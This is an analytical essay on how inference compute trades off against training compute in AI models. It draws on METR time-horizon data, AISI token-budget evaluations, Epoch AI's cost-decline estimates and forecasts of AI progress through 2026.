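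Zhao's own analysis found no model whose results clearly supported a falling failure rate, and for five frontier models the older METR data suggested a rising one. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao gives two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they get further into a task, or human time may be only a loose guide to difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) supports the first explanation. In long runs, agents rarely recovered from a mistake, and their accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, though the later steps may also have been harder.

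Under either explanation, if a model's outcomes mostly repeat, it will fail again on most of the tasks it fails once, so repeated sampling helps less than the small ratios in the lower rows suggest.

### A controlled test with arithmetic

Tasks that a program generates at random avoid much of this problem, because all instances of the same size are about equally hard. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made them by distillation, training them on the output of its larger model R1. The models had to add lists of numbers, check whether brackets matched, decide whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. Each task had 100 instances of each size, with sizes up to 500 items.

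In all four tasks, the success rate fell roughly exponentially with problem size, as in the toy model. For addition, the scale s was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Doubling the parameter count multiplied s by about 1.6. The bracket and odd-or-even tasks have only two possible answers, so the larger models' success rates levelled off near 50% instead of zero.

These estimates allow a more realistic version of the attempts table. If the fitted addition curves fall to zero and a perfect checker picks out correct answers, the smallest model needs about 34 times as many attempts as the largest to add 100 numbers, 1,100 times as many for 200 and 38,000 times as many for 300. The largest model uses 47 times as much compute per token, so the smallest uses less compute in total up to about 110 numbers, but about 24 times as much at 200 and 800 times as much at 300.

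That comparison assumes answers of similar length. This is roughly what Laber and colleagues found, as correct answers from larger models were not systematically shorter. On the task of finding an item in a list, doubling the list made correct answers only about 1.4 to 1.5 times longer. The number of tokens in a successful attempt grows as a power of the task's size, while the number of attempts per success grows exponentially, so on large enough tasks failed attempts account for most of the tokens.

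The experiment covers one family of models, and they differ in more than size because the largest is a version of Llama and the others are versions of Qwen. The tasks are also artificial. An agent with a calculator could add 500 numbers in one step, which would change the curve far more than any increase in parameters.

Solving harder problems may not resemble working through a chain of steps. Holmes and Schmitt use the exponential formula as a starting assumption for Project Euler, but point out that these problems often depend on finding one correct mathematical reduction rather than completing a long derivation without errors. If a model never finds that reduction, making fewer errors elsewhere doesn't help.

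### Checks along the way

The toy model's worst assumption is that every error makes the attempt fail. If a model notices and fixes half of its errors, the errors that ruin an attempt become half as frequent, so s doubles. On the 100-step task, that helps as much as making 148 times as many attempts, even though the checking might only double the tokens in each attempt. Models learn to do this partly through RL, so the saving depends on both RL and inference compute.

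Reliable outside checks help even more. Suppose a perfect test runs after every ten steps, and a model that fails the test repeats only those ten. The model with s = 10 passes 37% of the time, so it needs an average of 2.7 attempts for each group of ten steps. A 200-step task then takes as many steps as 2.7 full attempts, instead of 485 million. The model with s = 20 needs an average of 1.65 attempts for each group. The weaker model therefore uses 1.65 times as many steps as the stronger one, and this ratio doesn't depend on the task's length.

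How well inference compute can substitute for training compute depends on the longest stretch of work without a reliable check, not on the length of the whole task. The substitution may be easier for a month of programming with good tests than for an afternoon of reasoning in which nobody notices a mistake until the end.

Poor checkers have the opposite effect. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer it accepts. On a 20-step task, the weaker model's submitted answer is right 94% of the time and the better model's 98%. On a 100-step task, these figures fall to 0.5% and 40%. Making more attempts doesn't change them, because the ratio of accepted wrong answers to right ones stays the same. The weaker model's accuracy therefore has a ceiling, above which there is no finite exchange rate between inference compute and training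 compute.

### Newer models with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested how much recent models gain from working longer. Their main experiment used Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model did ten runs of every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a run ended early if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same.

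The table shows the average gain when the researchers raised the budget from the largest in typical use to their own limit. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
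| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained nearly as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. Its total gain seems small because its budget rose by less than 40%. HealthBench scores barely changed, even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. No benchmark gained close to the 30 points per tenfold increase that Ord found on the AIME, which is another reason not to apply his rate to other kinds of work.

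These are averages with a wide spread between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had received no feedback showing which one was. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the benchmarks.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. Two cybersecurity tests added data on ten models in all. On AISI's set of 71 shorter cybersecurity tasks, every model was still improving at 50 million tokens. On *The Last Ones*, the simulated network attack, Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it seemed unable to get further, while Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack when it levelled off and so had little left to gain.

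To find out what newer models did better, McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it uses on those tasks, and reliability is how often it solves them.

- Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cybersecurity tasks, the gains were significantly larger for harder tasks.
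- Reliability increased on every benchmark except HealthBench.
- Efficiency improved on four benchmarks, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Restricting the comparison to tasks that every model could solve gave a similar picture.

An exchange rate calculated from two models' token use on the same tasks reflects efficiency but misses most of the gain in what the models can solve. On FrontierMath, it would show almost no benefit from the newer models' extra training, even though they solved harder problems and solved them more often. This supports the ceiling objection, but the models also differ in pretraining, data and methods, so the evaluation can't show how much of the change RL caused.

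Low reach also doesn't prove that a task was impossible. A model that solves a task in 10% of its runs has only an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five, so it would usually appear unable to do the task. With 30 runs and a perfect checker to identify a correct one, it would have a 96% chance of success. Some of the gain in reach is therefore probably improved reliability on tasks where the older models' success rates were low but not zero.

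Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting more answers raised the score by 25 points when the model was told whether each one was correct and by 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no significant effect on success. Parallel sampling, which divides a fixed budget among separate runs, worked best on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model only has to produce an answer. It worked worst on tasks in which an agent builds up files and results. Each new run starts without that progress, so parallel sampling is a poor measure of what inference compute can achieve on long projects.

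### Working longer than in training

A model may also stop benefiting from more inference compute because it never learned to use that much on one task. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that can use only as much compute per task as they used in training from models that keep improving beyond that amount, an ability he calls compute extrapolation. If a model without this ability was trained with RL on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens, it would gain nothing from using a million. Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 lacked the ability, and that developers began to overcome this limit only within the past year, perhaps only in some subjects.

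One unusually long training task would not teach a model much, so Tillman ignores rare outliers. He defines N as the compute per task below which 99% of training compute falls. A model shows compute extrapolation if its performance keeps rising when it uses more than N on a task. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the improvement stops. The slope p compares the model's actual progress beyond N with what its earlier curve predicts:

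actual score = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N)),

where f is the curve fitted to results below N and C is the larger amount of compute. Suppose that a model scores 50% at N and the curve predicts 70% with ten times more compute. If the model actually reaches 60%, p is 0.5. A value of 1 would mean that the old trend simply continued.

Small networks that apply the same layers repeatedly allow a clean test of whether using more compute at inference than in training helps, because researchers know exactly how many repetitions the training used. In *Random Recursive Models* (2026), extra repetitions beyond that number improved performance on difficult mazes, although the gain levelled off. On hard Sudoku puzzles, accuracy rose at every depth tested. On an image-recognition test, a network trained with 16 repetitions stayed stable but gained no meaningful accuracy, and networks trained with few repetitions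 got worse when they ran for much longer. Whether extra repetitions helped therefore depended on both the task and the training. These networks are not language models, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

Developers don't publish how much compute their language models use per task in RL, so outsiders can rarely calculate N. One limit they can see is the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once. Ord notes that most published inference curves stop before reaching this limit, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond it, the software has to replace earlier work with a summary. Ord guesses that the curve bends there and continues with a slightly lower slope. McFadyen and colleagues' agents kept improving on several benchmarks well after the software began summarizing, so improvement doesn't always stop at the limit.

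An exchange rate based on extrapolated compute depends on when the developer trained the model. Extending the trend in o1's results by two orders of magnitude might overestimate how much inference could help o1, but underestimate how much it can help a model that has learned to work beyond its training lengths. Tillman expects the ceiling and slope to improve as developers get better at managing long contexts and teams of agents. If so, more training would make extra inference more valuable. Greenblatt also expects this, arguing that better models extend the range in which more tokens help.

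### When a long search is enough

A fixed model can solve some hard problems by searching for longer. In the programming olympiad, o1 passed the gold-medal threshold once it could submit 10,000 programs per problem. In Hex, search became more valuable relative to training as players approached perfect play. Both systems could judge success exactly, using either the contest's tests or the rules of the game. By contrast, 256 attempts and a learned verifier made almost no progress on Snell and colleagues' hardest mathematics questions.

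It is hard to tell whether the 2026 results on open mathematical problems came mainly from training or inference compute. OpenAI's breakthroughs came with a better pretrained model, which suggests that training contributed, but that model may also have searched for longer. A reader cannot tell from a finished proof whether the model solves such problems regularly or got lucky once in many thousands of attempts.

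The number of problems matters as well as their difficulty. The next table adds realistic costs to the toy model. The original model is the size of Chinchilla, which took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs to train, and each attempt uses 100,000 tokens. By Laber and colleagues' estimate for addition, doubling s takes about 2.7 times as many parameters. If the training text grows in proportion, training the larger model takes 4.4 × 10^24 FLOPs.

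| Steps without a check | Inference per solved problem, original model (FLOPs) | Inference per solved problem, larger model (FLOPs) | Solved problems needed to repay the new training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 1.0 × 10^17 | No number is enough |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10^20 | 5.7 × 10^18 | 14,000 |
| 150 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 6.9 × 10^19 | About 100 |
| 200 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^20 | 1 |

The exact figures mean little, because they combine an invented task with a result about adding numbers, but they show that a very unfavourable exchange rate doesn't always make training the better choice. At 100 steps, the smaller model needs 148 times as many attempts as the larger one, but using it to solve a single problem still takes about 14,000 times less compute than training the larger model. At 200 steps, training the larger model takes less compute even if there is only one problem to solve.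 With a perfect check after every ten steps, the smaller model would use less compute than the larger one at any task length.

Hard tasks most favour training compute when they have long stretches without a reliable check, when wrong answers can pass the final check, or when the model lacks a necessary idea. Inference compute can still be the better choice on a very hard problem if answers can be checked exactly, the model can build on partial results, and only a few people need the answer.

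For an unsolved problem, a developer usually can't tell in advance which case applies. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. The model might still succeed within the next thousand attempts, or it might need a billion.

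## Using exchange rates in forecasts

Forecasters usually want to know how fast AI will improve in general and what it will cost to use, rather than whether a model will solve a particular problem. Exchange rates affect both because they determine how much progress is lost when one kind of compute stops growing quickly, and how much extra inference would make up for it.

Suppose, using invented growth rates, that pretraining compute grows 4x a year, inference compute per task 3x, and RL compute 100x. Once RL compute catches up with pretraining compute, its growth slows to 4x a year. By Ord's exchange rates, one order of magnitude of inference compute is equivalent to two thirds of an order of magnitude of pretraining compute, and one order of magnitude of RL compute is equivalent to one third. The table converts the growth in all three into orders of magnitude of pretraining compute and adds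 them up.

| | Total growth before RL slows | Total growth after | Fall in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's rate for RL | 1.6 OOM a year | 1.1 OOM a year | 29% |
| RL as effective as inference | 2.3 OOM a year | 1.3 OOM a year | 41% |

A forecaster who thinks Ord underestimates RL should therefore expect faster progress throughout, but also a sharper slowdown when RL compute catches up. The calculation leaves out better algorithms, which may matter more than any of the three kinds of compute.

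### Ord's forecast

In October 2025, Ord predicted that growing compute would contribute less to AI progress than before. He thought that growth in pretraining compute had stalled and that RL was about to become expensive, leaving inference as the main way to get better results from more compute. He also expected overall progress to slow, but this was a secondary claim because it also depends on whether AI can speed up AI research and whether funding holds up.

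Developers pay for inference on every use, so if every query takes 100 times more compute and compute gets no cheaper, customers have to pay about 100 times more per query. Ord doubted that most customers would pay that much.

By Ord's exchange rates, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes 1,000 times more inference, so someone who now pays $1 a day for AI would have to pay $1,000 a day. Ord put the limit for most consumers at about $10 a day, which would cover only a tenfold increase in inference. The other factor of 100 would have to come from cheaper inference. He expected costs to fall by about half an order of magnitude a year, so consumers would wait four years for the full improvement.

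Some businesses already spend far more. OpenAI reports that in October 2026, one in ten of its researchers used at least $23,000 worth of coding agents a day at customer prices, about twice the September figure. The company also asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep these agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When asked separately about giving up their team's staff, the median answer was 40%.

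This suggests that agents are very valuable to some users, but it doesn't show that those users would pay much more for each query. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and a researcher can reach $23,000 by running many agents on fairly cheap tasks.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Epoch AI replied that high inference costs may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Developers can train small models to imitate larger ones, newer models often need fewer tokens, and chips and the software that runs models improve. Ord's study of agents' hourly costs couldn't show this decline because it included only models that were the best available at release.

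Epoch AI's main example is FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, nearly nine times fewer. But each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost almost three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a full year, which is at the slow end of Epoch AI's range.

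Epoch AI also imagines an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. After two years, the same job would cost $500 if costs fall tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fall fivefold a year. At those rates, the wait for costs to fall 100-fold in Ord's consumer example would shrink from four years to between two and three.

The decline may slow, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Models below some size may not make good general agents, however well developers train them. Small models that learn from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the measured decline may be faster than the one customers see.

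Ord mainly considers the cost of the best results available at any time, while Epoch AI measures the cost of getting the same result later. Both costs matter to a forecast, and they can move in opposite directions. Suppose the best results each year need ten times as many tokens as the year before. The table shows the cost of a task at the frontier, relative to today, if token prices fall at different rates.

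| Yearly fall in the cost of a token | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 3.2 times (Ord) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 5 times | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 10 times | Same as today | Same as today | Same as today |

If today's best result costs $100, the price of a token falls fivefold in a year, and next year's best result takes ten times as many tokens, then next year's best result will cost $200 and today's will cost only $20 to reproduce. A forecaster should use the $200 figure to predict when AI will first be able to do something at an acceptable price, and the $20 figure to predict when most people will be able to afford what AI can do today.

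Using Epoch AI's 5-to-10-times decline directly in this table can count the same saving twice. Part of that decline comes from newer models needing fewer tokens, which a tenfold rise in the tokens they actually use already reflects. In that case, the relevant figure is the price per token, which rose in the FrontierMath example. The bottom two rows are therefore optimistic unless the tenfold rise refers to the tokens an older model would have needed.

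### How the token budget changes measured progress

Forecasters often extend a trend in time horizons, but METR notes that a time horizon doesn't fully specify how many tokens the model may use. This matters little if the model stops improving with more tokens long before it costs as much as a human, but a great deal if it is still improving at that cost.

On its cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. This horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. Twenty times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long, so each doubling took about three times as many tokens on average. Greenblatt's guess was eight times as many, although he was describing the flatter part of the curve.

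At the earlier pace of one doubling every 4.7 months, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. A forecaster who compared an old result at 2.5 million tokens with a new one at 50 million would therefore mistake the effect of the larger budget for more than a year of progress.

For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was also about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If that difference applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold a year instead of 6-fold.

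The steeper trend is another sign that an exchange rate measured on last year's model can underestimate how much extra inference helps this year's model. AISI's result covers only narrow cybersecurity tasks, where agents can test their work, so the difference may be smaller on other tasks.

### Time horizons in 2026

*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, predicted that the doubling time of METR's horizons would probably return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. Horizons had been doubling about every 3.5 months since 2024, twice as fast as before. By the time growth slowed, two fast years would have made horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. The prediction can now be partly checked.

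The slowdown the essay predicted had not appeared by November, though it could still come in 2027. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached 27 hours at a 50% success rate on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025.

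A forecast can depend on which success rate the forecaster chooses. One reader of the essay noted that growth in horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to its older, slower pace after o3, though growth at 50% had not. The author wanted more data before calling this a trend.

One of Ord's premises also looks weaker now that OpenAI's pretraining scores are improving again. But Zvi reports that Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's chart is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text for the test. Even if the improvement is real, we can't tell from the scores how much came from more compute and how much from better methods.

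### Why fast progress doesn't settle the returns to compute

Ord's claim about RL concerns the slope when the methods stay the same, while progress from year to year also includes improvements in the methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. On a chart of capability against compute, better software moves the curve to the left. If the slope is *b* points per tenfold increase, then

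yearly gain = *b* × (growth in compute + growth in efficiency),

with both kinds of growth in orders of magnitude.

Suppose that models gain 20 points a year while compute grows fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. If the slope *b* is 20 points per order of magnitude, compute accounts for 12 points, and better methods that make compute 2.5 times more effective account for the rest. If *b* is 10, compute accounts for 6 points, and methods have to make compute 25 times more effective. A 20-point gain is consistent with either slope, so measuring the slope requires training runs that vary the compute and keep the methods fixed.

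Anthropic's figures suggest that better methods have had a very large effect. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high, which is a problem for any slope calculated from them.

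Like OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but different capability scores, which IT之家 reports as 130, 133 and 140. These figures can't confirm or refute Ord's rate, because they don't separate the effect of RL compute from the effects of better RL methods and longer answers.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but was very uncertain about this estimate.

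Outsiders can't check most of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But if METR is right, progress can speed up even while the return on each kind of compute stays the same or falls.

Fast progress is evidence against any forecast that AI as a whole would already have slowed. Ord's narrower claim, that compute contributes less than it used to, is compatible with everything Kaplan and METR found. But if Ord is right, an exchange rate is less useful on its own, because a forecaster could get the rate exactly right and still miss most of the coming improvement.

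### A forecast based on training compute

A forecast can account for better methods by assuming that they also depend on compute, because researchers need compute to run experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on this assumption. It starts from the observation that time horizons and OpenAI's research and training compute had both grown at steady and nearly equal rates.

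In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Growth in efficiency depends on experimental compute, and ideas can get harder to find as efficiency improves. After a short adjustment, this gives

horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth.

γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same, and λ/β is the growth in efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. For example, if γ is 0.5 and λ/β is 1, a tenfold increase in training compute alone makes the horizon 3.2 times as long. If experimental compute also grows tenfold, the algorithms improve too, and the horizon becomes ten times as long in total. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

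To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to keep the algorithms nearly fixed. On logarithmic axes, horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers estimated most horizons from other benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly, and they consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

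The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% because models would reach that milestone later even without the slowdown, so more of the progress toward it would happen at the slower pace. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would slip by one year, and one due five years later would slip by five.

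Recent progress has been faster than this forecast predicted. If a work month is 167 hours, the horizon must grow about sixfold from METR's 27 hours, which would take nine to ten months at the current pace. Models would reach a one-month horizon in autumn 2027, before the projected compute slowdown begins. This is only an extrapolation, and METR's new tasks may be easier for models than a typical month of work because their answers can be checked.

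A bigger problem for the forecast is that horizons and compute no longer seem to grow together. Horizons used to grow about 3.3-fold a year, close to the growth in compute, but they now grow tenfold a year. METR also estimates that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the assumption that compute limits research more than labour does is doubtful. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model stops applying if AI can speed up its own development without more compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so slower compute growth could matter even if the effect is smaller than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

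The forecast also has no separate term for inference compute. Models used far more tokens per task in 2025 than in 2019, and the forecast treats the resulting gains as coming from training and better algorithms. If token budgets keep growing after growth in training compute slows, horizons should grow faster than forecast. In AISI's result, 20 times more tokens made the horizon seven times longer, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Adding that gain to the forecast would count some of the gains from inference twice, so a forecaster would first have to measure the past trend at a fixed token budget.

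### What a usable rate must state

These forecasts go wrong mostly when someone applies a rate or trend to conditions where nobody measured it. A usable exchange rate has to come with six pieces of information. The table shows which of these are available for Ord's rate of 10,000 times more RL compute to match 100 times more inference compute.

| What a rate must state | Ord's rate |
|---|---|
| Type of task | Short competition mathematics problems with checkable answers |
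| Target score | A rise from 20% to 80% on the AIME |
| Starting model | An early version of o1, with unpublished training compute |
| Token budget | A 100-fold range, with no published token counts |
| Way of spending inference | Longer reasoning in a single attempt |
| Number of uses | Not needed for the rate itself |

The first two entries limit the exchange rate to a narrow range of uses. The type of task matters even when a trend looks smooth, because averages can hide large differences between tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

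Without the starting model's training compute or any token counts, nobody can place a current model on Ord's curves. A forecaster can't tell whether a model that already writes a million tokens per problem would gain from writing 100 times more, or whether its next tenfold increase in RL compute would add as much as o1's did.

The number of times a model is used doesn't change the exchange rate, but it does affect whether developers spend on training or inference. A forecast of which models companies will build therefore needs an estimate of demand as well as an exchange rate.
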